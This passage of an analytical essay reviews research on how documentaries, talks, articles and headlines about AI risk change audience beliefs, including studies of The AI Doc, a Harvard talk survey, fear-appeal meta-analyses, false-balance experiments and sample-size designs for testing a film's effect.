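Tristan Harris's hope that the film will create common knowledge has weaker support. Across eight studies, stories changed people's beliefs about what others do or approve of by 0.058 standard deviations, an effect that could easily be due to chance.

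### Blaming a person or blaming a system

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished two ways the news presents a problem. An episodic report follows a particular person or event, such as a family that cannot pay its heating bill. A thematic report describes general conditions, such as a national rise in poverty.

In experiments collected in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), Iyengar showed people television news with different versions of a report and then asked who was responsible for the problem. Viewers of thematic reports on poverty mostly blamed social and economic conditions. Viewers of episodic reports put more of the blame on poor people themselves. The pattern did not hold for unemployment, which people mostly blamed on the economy and the government whichever version they saw.

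Applying this to AI requires an extra assumption, because the individuals in Iyengar's poverty reports suffered from the problem, whereas a builder helps to cause it. If viewers look for explanations in whoever is on screen, a story about one builder should lead them to think AI's future depends on his character. Viewers of *Artificial* would then conclude that OpenAI needs a more honest chief executive, and viewers of *The Thinking Game* would conclude that AI is in safe hands. Neither group would have much reason to want a law that binds every company.

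*The AI Doc* gives a thematic account of the race, but much of it comes from individuals with memorable faces. Researchers could find out whether viewers took away the thematic account or a story about individuals by asking them whether things would go differently if someone else ran the leading companies.

### What people have on their minds

Agenda-setting is the effect of media coverage on which issues people consider important. Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder demonstrated it in experiments published in 1982. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch the evening news for several days, and secretly edited the programmes to add reports on one problem. In the first experiment, viewers who saw extra reports on weaknesses in US defence moved defence from sixth to second place among eight national problems. In another, extra reports on pollution had a similar effect, but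 extra reports on inflation did not, because viewers had already ranked inflation first.

A story about AI's builders should therefore make AI more salient, even if it doesn't change anyone's beliefs about its danger. The increase should be largest among people who had thought little about AI and smallest where AI is already a constant topic.

But the New Haven viewers watched what they took to be ordinary news over several evenings, whereas a film lasts one evening. Rahmani and colleagues found only four studies of whether narrative entertainment changes people's priorities. The average effect was 0.163 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.129 to 0.455, so the evidence is consistent with either no effect or a large one.

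The 1982 experiments also found that viewers gave more weight, when judging President Carter's overall performance, to his handling of the problem they had just seen covered, an effect researchers call priming. A similar effect could change trust in AI developers. Someone who has just seen *Artificial* may rate OpenAI by its leader's honesty, whereas a day earlier she would have rated it by how useful she finds ChatGPT. Her trust score would fall even though she had learned nothing new about the company.

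### Fear, and something to do about it

Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach ran the classic experiment on frightening messages in 1953. They gave groups of US high-school students talks on dental hygiene, some mild and some with alarming pictures of diseased mouths. A week later, a net 36% of the students who heard the mildest talk had moved towards the recommended habits, compared with 8% of those who heard the most frightening one. *Appeal to fear in health care*, a later review, lists the defensive reactions Janis and Feshbach identified: people stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or avoid the subject and play down the threat.

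Later research has mostly found the opposite. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people and found that frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. They found no circumstances in which such messages backfired. The effects were weaker when a message didn't assure people that they could act or that acting would help, and stronger when it recommended a one-time action rather than a repeated one.

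Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that defensive reactions were most common when a message was very frightening and gave people little confidence that they could do anything about the threat. Some viewers may therefore dismiss a terrifying film even if it moves the audience as a whole in the direction its makers wanted.

For a film with a call to action, telling people that the action is effective seems to help more than telling them that they are able to do it. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) pooled 158 comparisons of intentions and behaviour, covering 19,736 people. Messages that presented the action as effective had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that did not. In the audience of 100, that is 64 people against 57. Reassuring people about their own ability made no clear difference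 (0.29 with it, 0.31 without), although only one study had varied the two kinds of assurance independently.

*The AI Doc* ends with a QR code, which makes it easy for viewers to act. On this evidence, the film would do more good by convincing them that pressing their representatives works, for example by showing a case where public pressure changed a law. Results are harder to promise here than with a vaccine, because one viewer's phone call cannot stop a race between companies.

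Frightening films about AI may also have less effect than this meta-analysis's overall result suggests. About 80% of the messages it covered concerned health. The 11 comparisons on the environment or society had an average effect of only 0.06, enough to raise a share of 50 people in 100 to 52. AI policy is more like those subjects than like personal health habits such as brushing one's teeth.

### Slow learning from years of films

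A single film may change beliefs less than a lifetime of viewing does. In the 1970s the communication researcher George Gerbner argued that watching a lot of television gradually leads people to see the real world as more like the one on screen, which he called cultivation. His evidence came from surveys in which heavy viewers gave higher estimates of the danger of violence than light viewers did. But Paul Hirsch reanalysed the data in 1980 and found that much of the link disappeared after he adjusted for several differences between the groups at once.

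In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) looked for media influence on views of AI by surveying 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. When asked what came to mind first about AI, 11% mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films and their murderous computer Skynet. Yet people who watched a lot of science fiction were no more or less supportive of AI than others, and their support changed no differently over the six months. Learning about technology from documentaries did not predict support either.

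People who followed technology news almost daily shifted towards supporting AI by about 0.3 points more, on a five-point scale, than people who rarely followed it. The researchers attribute this to the news being mostly favourable. Of 114 news stories from the same months, 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger that might get out of control.

A correlation from a single survey cannot show whether reading about AI makes people like it or people who already like AI read more about it. Questioning the same people twice reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. A programmer might read technology news in March and grow keener on AI by October because of something at work. Three survey questions also measure a person's initial enthusiasm imperfectly, so some of the enthusiasm that led people to the news may still look like an effect of the news.

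Science fiction fans who often talked about technology became less supportive than fans who never talked about it. This could matter to Daniel Kwan, who wants audiences to discuss *The AI Doc* afterwards. But all three combined effects the study tested, including this one, explained less than one percentage point of the variation in attitudes.

The second wave ended two years before ChatGPT came out. If the effect depends on the dominant tone of coverage, the habit that made people more favourable to AI in 2020 could make them less favourable in a year of alarming headlines.

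### What each type of story should do

The table combines these mechanisms into predictions. "Partly tested" means researchers have tested a short message about AI with a similar slant. Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which people who saw AI presented as progress supported it more than people who saw it presented as a danger. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 that headlines about AI catastrophe raised concern about it. "Untested" means the prediction rests on research into other subjects.

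| Outcome | Admiring profile | Exposé | Dispute between camps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salience | Small rise (untested) | Rise (untested) | Rise (untested) |
| Belief about how likely a harm is | Little change, unless the builder himself gives a warning (untested) | Higher for the harms shown, little change for others (untested) | Direction unclear (untested) |
| Worry | Slightly lower (untested) | Higher (partly tested) | Higher if the narrator is afraid (untested) |
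| Trust in developers | Higher, mainly for the person profiled (untested) | Lower, mainly for the person exposed (untested) | Depends on whose side viewers see events from (untested) |
| Support for policy | Less support for restrictions (partly tested) | More support for restrictions (partly tested), unless viewers think a new boss would be enough (untested) | More support if viewers believe that action works (untested) |

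The most informative test would be how the exposé affects viewers' policy views, because the mechanisms lead to different predictions. Research on fear and negative messages suggests that viewers will want AI restricted, while Iyengar's work suggests that they will want one man replaced. *Artificial* opens on 25 December, so a pollster still has time to ask people before then whether Altman should run OpenAI and whether the law should limit every AI company, and to ask the same people again in January.

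## Measuring what a talk, article or film changes in its audience

Nobody appears to have published a study of how *The AI Doc*, or any other documentary about AI, affected its viewers' beliefs. When the film reached Netflix, the Center for Humane Technology asked supporters to share it with five people and host screenings, but it gave no figures on how earlier audiences' views had changed. The closest evidence comes from studies of a talk at Harvard, some news articles and short videos, and from a few experiments with written texts. The strength of these studies' designs varies widely.

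| Design | What it can show | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exit poll: question the audience afterwards | Whether people liked the film, and whether they think it changed them | What they believed before |
| Before-and-after survey | Whether their answers changed | Whether the film was the reason |
| Before-and-after survey with a control group | Whether viewers changed more than other people did | Whether viewers would have changed more anyway |
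| Randomised experiment | Whether the film caused the change | Whether it has the same effect on people who choose to watch it |

### Exit polls

*Melania*, a documentary about the US First Lady, opened in early 2026 and got an A from CinemaScore, which polls cinemagoers. The box-office analyst David A. Gross told NPR that the audience matched the Trump fan base (Michigan Public, 2026). So the grade shows that people who already admired Melania Trump enjoyed the film, but it is no evidence that anyone came to admire her.

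Asking people whether a film changed their views is only slightly better. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson had 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. Wilson then asked how the text had affected their concern, and 79% said they were more concerned. But people remember their earlier opinions badly, and the question makes it obvious which answer the researcher hopes for. Someone who was already worried may tick "more concerned" to say that the subject is worrying.

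Wilson did assign the texts at random. But every participant read an alarming text, so the random assignment could only show whether one text worked better than another, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance.

Counting actions avoids relying on people's memories. By early April 2026, according to Slashdot, 6,948 people had signed up on *The AI Doc*'s website. Signing up takes more effort than answering a poll, but some of these people may have been campaigning about AI for years. To credit the film with the sign-ups, an evaluator would need to know how many of these people would have joined a similar campaign without it.

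National polls could not have found the film's early viewers either. The film took about $1.27 million in US cinemas, according to the box-office tracking site The Numbers. Assuming an average ticket price of $12, that is about 106,000 tickets, or roughly one for every 2,500 American adults. A poll of 1,000 people would probably not have included anyone who saw it in a cinema.

### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

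On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard book talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

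*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of audience members before and after a talk. They answered anonymously through a QR code or web address. The main question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, and offered seven answers from under 5% to above 95%. The survey received 129 responses before the talk and 113 after it, and Kestin and Soares could match both responses for 89 people.

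The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares calculated these averages by treating each answer as the midpoint of its range. Estimates changed more among people who had heard less about the subject.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
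| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone matched, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The paper's abstract leads with the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. This rise is much larger than six points mostly because the answer ranges are wide. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer when the answers are put in order. It moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, so the midpoint rose by 20 points. One person changing an answer can be enough to cause such a jump. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times.

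Chance is a poor explanation for the overall rise. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. Kestin and Soares calculate that a tendency to move up would make this split 3,734 times as likely as it would be if people were equally likely to move either way. The calculation doesn't show why they moved up.

### What could be wrong with the six points

The survey had no control group. This matters less over an hour-long talk than it would over a month, because hardly anything else could have influenced the audience in that time. A control group, such as the audience of another Harvard book talk, would still have shown how much people's answers change when they are asked the same question twice.

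The audience was also unusual. It started at 50%, while the median was 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, in a 2023 survey. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. Kestin and Soares compared each person's answers before and after the talk, so self-selection didn't produce the six-point rise. But people who spend an evening hearing this argument are probably more open to it than people who come across a film on Netflix.

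Pressure to agree is harder to dismiss. The audience was asked for a number just after hearing a speaker argue for a high one. Anonymity helps, as Kestin and Soares point out, but people can want to be agreeable even in private. Kestin and Soares also argue that the changes were real because people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident too, which suggests they felt clearer about the subject, not more confused. That is reasonable, but someone who went along with the speaker could easily have reported higher confidence as well. A survey a week later, sent by somebody with no visible link to the talk, would be a better check.

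Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the paper about the talk's effect, and his co-author ran the conversation. The paper discloses both roles and lists most of the limitations above. Their involvement doesn't make the counts wrong, but it gives readers reason to look closely at the authors' choices, such as putting the median rather than the average in the abstract.

About half of the audience is missing from the results. Of the 91 unmatched people, 40 answered only before the talk, 24 answered only afterwards, and roughly 27 didn't answer at all. Suppose none of them changed their minds:

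(89 × 6.4 + 91 × 0) / 180 ≈ 3.2

The average shift for the whole room would then be about 3 points. This calculation tests how much the missing people matter and does not estimate what they thought. Those who left early may have been the least convinced, or they may have left for unrelated reasons. The rise would disappear only if they had lowered their estimates by more than 6 points on average, which seems unlikely.

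The pattern among newcomers and experts is interesting, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 15 people said they had heard a little, and only ten were experts. If experts were as likely to move up as people who had heard a great deal, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people whose views had just changed might underestimate how much they had known before.

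The talk probably raised estimates among the people who stayed and answered, especially those new to the subject. It is unknown how much of the increase would have lasted until the following week.

### Earlier tests of articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory (2023), a non-profit that works to raise public awareness of such risks, ran the first tests of this kind in December 2022. It showed news articles and videos about AI and extinction to 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten surveys of 50 people each. On average, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% before seeing the material and 20.3% afterwards. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, but they also had different speakers and sources.

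The Observatory also counted how many participants had become more "aware", for example by ranking AI higher among possible causes of extinction. The share averaged 40% and ranged from 26% to 64%. This measure treats people who moved down the same as people who didn't move, so if answers changed only at random, the upward changes would still count as increased awareness and the downward changes would not offset them.

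The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* reported seven more surveys of 50 Americans, from April 2023. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* raised the average estimate by 11 points, while another article in *Time* and one from Fox News each raised it by about 4. The Observatory suggested that people respond more to outlets they trust, but its own results were mixed. A Fox News video did about as well as an article in *The Economist*, which participants trusted much more. Groups of 50 are also too small to rank the items. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points (an assumption), each average change is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, so even the gap between the best and worst items could be chance.

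These two rounds show why a control group matters over longer periods. Before seeing anything, 6.9% of participants in the first round and 12.3% in the second, four months later, named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. The rise could be partly due to ChatGPT becoming famous in between, or to the second round having no Dutch participants. A pollster who surveyed a film's audience at those two times, without a control group, could have credited the film with the rise.

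### A fake argument as a control

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, Grace and Young (2024) asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, showed each person one short argument, and asked again. Ten of the eleven arguments were real arguments that AI is risky. To check what a before-and-after survey picks up, the eleventh had the same introduction but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

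In the main survey of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The real arguments raised estimates by an average of only 1.3 points. The music argument was among the three worst at raising estimates but also among the three that people found most compelling, though Grace and Young thought it looked much like the others overall. People may have found it compelling as an argument about music. Viewers' ratings of how convincing a film was are therefore an unreliable measure of whether it changed their views.

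The way people gave their answers mattered too. People who moved a slider changed their answers more often than people who typed a number, probably because it is hard to put a slider in the same spot twice. People who chose from ranges gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because options such as "under 1%" made a low answer seem more normal.

The 1.3 points show that a before-and-after survey about AI risk can easily produce a small result, and that an evaluator needs to know what an irrelevant message would have done before drawing strong conclusions from one. They don't show that the rise at Harvard wasn't real, since Grace and Young call their poll "small and scrappy" and its arguments were much shorter than an hour's talk.

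An early round of the same poll listed counterarguments below each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Grace and Young suspect the counterarguments were the reason, because estimates rose overall after they removed them.

### Randomised experiments with texts

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a common criticism of AI journalism, that describing AI in human terms changes what readers believe about it. They took published articles about either large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as Netflix, and edited each article into two versions with the same content. In one version, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", which becomes "the mechanisms behind them" in the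 other.

Participants in the United States answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who scored below 7 out of 9 on a reading test, which left 815 of 900 responses. Of these, 718 came from people who had read one of the four edited packets. The questions covered 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, and whether safety testing works.

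The human-like wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, which was whether AI will match human teachers. This is stronger than a failure to find an effect, because they used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses and so can distinguish evidence of no effect from insufficient data.

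This bears on Emily Bender and Decca Muldowney's objection to lines in *The AI Doc* that make AI sound more capable than it is. Hou and colleagues note that an earlier study, which Bender co-wrote, also found that human-like descriptions did not affect people's trust in AI systems overall. Hearing such language for one evening probably does little harm, though hearing it for years might do more. Hou and colleagues kept the facts the same in both versions, so their results don't bear on the critics' objections to false statements.

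Pictures may matter less than words too. In the 2021 experiment that presented AI as either progress or a danger, Brewer and Wilson also varied the images, some of which showed menacing AIs from films. The images had no effect by themselves but changed how people responded to the text.

Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people unedited excerpts that warned of catastrophe, to check that a single reading session could change people's minds. These readers did become more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if their view of AI's effect on society had changed as if it had not. But there was no clear evidence either way on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, which is surprising given what the excerpts were about.

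This last comparison is weaker than the main experiment, because Hou and colleagues compared the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers. They also asked different questions before and after about safety testing and loss of control, and that change alone may have altered the answers. It doesn't bias the main experiment's comparison, because both groups got the same change of questions. The result on AI's overall effect is the most reliable of the three, because that question stayed the same.

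*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's dissertation by Johanna, then a student at Oxford, is the best controlled test of alarming texts among these studies. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a frightening article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or a control group. The frightening article raised the share who rated existential risk from AI as extremely high from 2% to 9%. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

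All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though its lead could be due to chance. Its readers were also more likely to think that regulation would work, which fits the wider finding that frightening messages do better when they present the recommended action as effective. The film that most increases perceived risk may therefore not be the one that most increases policy support, so measuring only one of these could mislead an evaluator.

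Johanna used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences. Johanna also warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Most other randomised work on AI stories also uses text. For example, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used headlines to compare warnings about existential risk with warnings about immediate harms.

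### A model for testing a whole film

A study of a film on a different subject offers a better model. *Content that's as good as contact?* (Ankori-Karlinsky, Blair and colleagues, 2025) tested a 50-minute documentary in which Democrats and Republicans meet at a workshop and learn to talk to each other. The filmmakers wanted an independent evaluation to help them argue for wider distribution, so they went to outside researchers.

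The researchers randomly assigned Americans from a polling company's panel to watch the documentary, one of two five-minute versions of it, a 50-minute placebo film about wildebeest migration, or nothing. The placebo group also spent most of an hour watching a film and knew they were in a study, so comparing them with the people who watched the full documentary isolates the documentary's own effect.

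Participants answered the main survey an average of five days after watching the documentary, by which time any urge to please the researchers had probably faded. The documentary reduced hostility towards the other party. It also made people more interested in activities that bring the parties together, but no more willing to invest in them.

The main weakness of such a study is that people drop out. Of the 2,573 people assigned to a group, 82% answered the survey at five days and 63% answered another at about 50 days. If the people who disliked a film stop replying, the film will look more effective than it was. An evaluator should check whether viewers of the film and of the placebo drop out at the same rate, and whether those who leave started with different views from those who stay.

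Results may come soon from a similar experiment about technology and work. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a plan to show 1,500 people one of three short videos: how technology replaces workers, how it makes them more productive, or an unrelated idea in economics. The outcomes include support for regulating AI. The registry entry lists no results. The videos are economics lessons with no builders and no plot, so even if they change viewers' opinions, they would be a limited guide to the effects of a film like *The AI Doc*.

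### Designing a study of the next film

The simplest good way to test whether the next documentary about AI's builders changes viewers' estimates of the chance of extinction would be to copy the wildebeest study. The evaluator would ask about all five outcomes, from salience to policy, and mix in questions about other subjects so that participants can't easily guess the study's purpose. Participants would type their estimates as numbers, both before the film and about a week after it.

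The number of participants depends on how large an effect the evaluator wants to be able to detect. The figures that follow are assumptions, except where they come from a named study. Say the film raises the average estimate by 5 points, a little less than the rise at Harvard. Say also that individual estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a wide spread but a plausible one for a question on which people disagree so much. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. These two choices supply the 1.96 and the 0.84 in the formula:

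people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 5² ≈ 565

So the study needs about 1,130 people to finish it, or 565 in each group. If participants drop out as fast as they did in the wildebeest study, the evaluator would have to start with about 900 in each group to have that many left after 50 days.

Other designs need very different numbers.

| Design | Difference to detect | People in each group |
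| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment to the film or a placebo | 5 points | 565 |
| The same, using each person's earlier answer (correlation of 0.7 with the later one) | 5 points | 290 |
| The same as the first, but with whole audiences of 50 assigned together | 5 points | 1,120 |
| The same as the first, with a yes-or-no question | 54% against 50% | 2,440 |
| Random invitations that raise viewing by 20 percentage points | 1 point | 14,000 |

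Surveying people beforehand nearly halves the sample needed, because much of the variation in later answers comes from differences that already existed. An evaluator could test the full cinemas that Daniel Kwan recommends by randomly choosing what each audience sees, but this would require a larger sample. People who watch and talk together end up with similar views, so 50 of them provide less information than 50 strangers. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, lists this similarity among the factors that determine sample size. The table assumes that 2% of the variation in views lies between audiences, which is enough to nearly double the sample needed.

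The yes-or-no row assumes that a film persuades four viewers in 100, as one realistically might. A study of 565 people in each group would usually miss an effect that small, and the researchers might then wrongly report that the film had done nothing.

The last row is for an evaluator who wants to study people watching at home when they choose to. The evaluator can't force anyone to watch, but can send a randomly chosen half of the participants a free rental and a reminder. Suppose 25% of the invited people and 5% of the others watch the film. The evaluator still has to compare everyone invited with everyone not invited, whether or not they watched, because comparing viewers with non-viewers would bring back self-selection.

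That dilutes the effect. Suppose the film moves people who watch because of the invitation by 5 points, but only an extra 20 in 100 watch. The average for the whole invited group then rises by 0.20 × 5 = 1 point. Detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people, or about 14,000 in each group. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* explains that the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference in take-up. If the invitations raised viewing by only 10 points, the study would need 100 times the original sample, or more than 56,000 people in each group.

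The evaluator could then divide the 1 point by 0.20 to recover the 5-point effect on people who watched because of the invitation. This works only if the invitation has no effect of its own. A message about a film on the dangers of AI might make people think about AI even if they never watch it, so the other half should get an invitation to a different film. People invited to the AI film can also distort the comparison by talking about it with people in the control group. Collins's *Threats to the integrity of the experiment* lists such spillovers among the common problems, and they are especially likely when a film's makers urge viewers to talk about it. The evaluator should at least avoid inviting one member of a household and using another as a control.

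A lottery would need far fewer people than general invitations. The evaluator asks who would like a free ticket and draws lots among those who say yes. If 80% of the winners go and 10% of the losers buy their own ticket, the viewing rates differ by 70 percentage points. The expected difference is then 3.5 points, and the study needs about 1,150 people in each group. The result would apply only to people who want to see the film, but those are the people its makers are most likely to reach. The same method would have worked at Harvard if more people had wanted to come than the room could hold. Losers may be annoyed and answer differently, so the evaluator should promise them a ticket for after the final survey.

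## Judging stories told as a dispute between dreamers and doomers

Some critics of *The AI Doc* object to how it alternates between people who expect great benefits from AI and people who expect catastrophe. They say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, and that giving both camps similar time misleads viewers about what experts think. Others doubt that such talk moves anyone to act. These are all claims about audiences, so experiments can test them, but the experiments below used headlines, written comments and mock television debates rather than whole films.

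### Does extinction crowd out other harms?

*Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a subtler version of this complaint, saying that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

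Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the same *New York Times* style.

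The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines, compared with reading nothing.

| Belief | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is capable of causing catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely in the next ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
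| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance, enough that some would seem to come true by chance. After they adjusted for this, only three effects in the table remained clear: both rises in the first row and the 0.18 in the second. So the warnings made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think it could cause everyday harm.

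Only the −0.42 result looks like distraction. Its adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the larger third experiment did not repeat it. The plausible range in that experiment, back-calculated from the unadjusted P value, is about −0.2 to +0.4, so any distraction in it was small on a ten-point scale.

Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. The complaint seems to depend on the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, but there is no sign of that in these ratings.

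The result is harder to apply to a film. Five headlines take a minute or two to read and have no frightened narrator or chief executive to like or dislike, so a film could have a larger effect on both kinds of concern. Participants in the experiments also answered direct questions about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which reminded them of those harms. If a film about extinction made viewers stop thinking about these other harms for a couple of weeks, such questions would not reveal it, because viewers could still rate job losses as highly as before once reminded of them.

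An open question such as "What worries you most about AI?" would be a better test. Most people give only one or two answers, so one worry can displace another. An evaluator could ask it a week after people watch either a film or a placebo, and count how many in each group mention an immediate harm.

People may be able to worry about extinction without worrying less about deepfakes, but a 104-minute film that spends more time on one has less time for the other. Newspaper space and time in parliamentary hearings are limited in the same way. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones.

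The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, has said he was wrong. In remarks quoted in the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he says there could be distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, or among the groups that lobby governments. He thinks the evidence has gone against both, since campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work without wanting to cooperate. The post suggests that any harm has been to AI safety, because disputes over AI ethics have made some US officials hostile to the word "safety". Both his view and the post's are impressions of politics, which are much weaker evidence than the experiments.

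A reader commenting on that post raised another untested possibility, that warnings about immediate harms might reduce concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included a group that read only about immediate harms, and their data are public, so researchers could use them to test this.

### Does showing two camps mislead people?

In journalism, false balance means giving two sides equal standing when nearly all the experts are on one side. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether this misleads people even when they know how the experts are actually divided.

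Koehler showed about 400 Americans one of four statements about economics, along with a table of how many economists on an expert panel agreed with it. The panel was nearly united on two of the statements and divided on the other two. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars. But 40% agreed that information technology and automation are a central reason for stagnant wages, while 24% disagreed and 35% were unsure.

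Half the participants saw only the table. The others also read a comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. The comments made the near-unanimous panels look clearly less united, and made people less willing to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the divided questions, the comments had very little effect on how much agreement people saw.

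The order of the comments affected one measure. People who read the agreeing economist first were more willing to base policy on the panel's view (3.25 against 2.87 on a five-point scale). *The AI Doc* puts its pessimists first, so a researcher with access to the footage could usefully test the opposite order.

Climate change is the standard example of false balance. In three experiments, Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) found that contrarian views lowered people's estimates of how far climate scientists agree, even when the mainstream view was also presented and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. A statement afterwards about the weight of expert opinion removed this effect. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder* (2022), Rapp says that people shown two apparently equal sides may choose the more soothing one, deciding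 not to worry because somebody says there is no need to. Viewers could easily respond this way to a film that introduces its optimists as a comfort to a frightened father-to-be.

*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) is the closest of these studies to a film. In three experiments, 887 people, nearly all German students, watched a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. Sometimes three supporters of vaccination faced three opponents, and sometimes five supporters faced one opponent. The opponents' arguments made viewers less willing to be vaccinated, and the five-to-one line-up did not reliably reduce this effect, even in the experiment where all six guests spoke.

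The debate did less damage when a supporter answered the opponent's claims. Reading a short explanation of false balance beforehand also reduced the damage to people's willingness to be vaccinated.

An evaluator who only counts the pessimists and optimists in a film may therefore be measuring something that hardly affects the audience. It probably matters more whether anyone answers a false claim, which supports the critics who faulted Daniel Roher for leaving such claims unanswered.

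### Do AI researchers agree?

These experiments show what happens when a story hides a consensus. They apply to AI only if a consensus exists there too, and surveys of researchers seem at first to conflict on whether one does.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and asked about extinction in several ways. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives the share who put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more. A University College London survey asked researchers in more than 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam and her colleagues sorted the 3,718 answers by hand, and she reports them in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three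 risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025–2030.

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| What is the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? (1,321 researchers) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Is the chance of something that bad at least 10%? (same survey) | Yes for 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question |
| What worries you most about AI? | Malicious use 10.6%, misuse 9.9%, misinformation 8.8%, existential risk 3.4% |
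| Which three risks concern you most for the next five years? | Weapons and cyberattacks 26.8%, concentration of power 23.5%, disinformation 22.1% |

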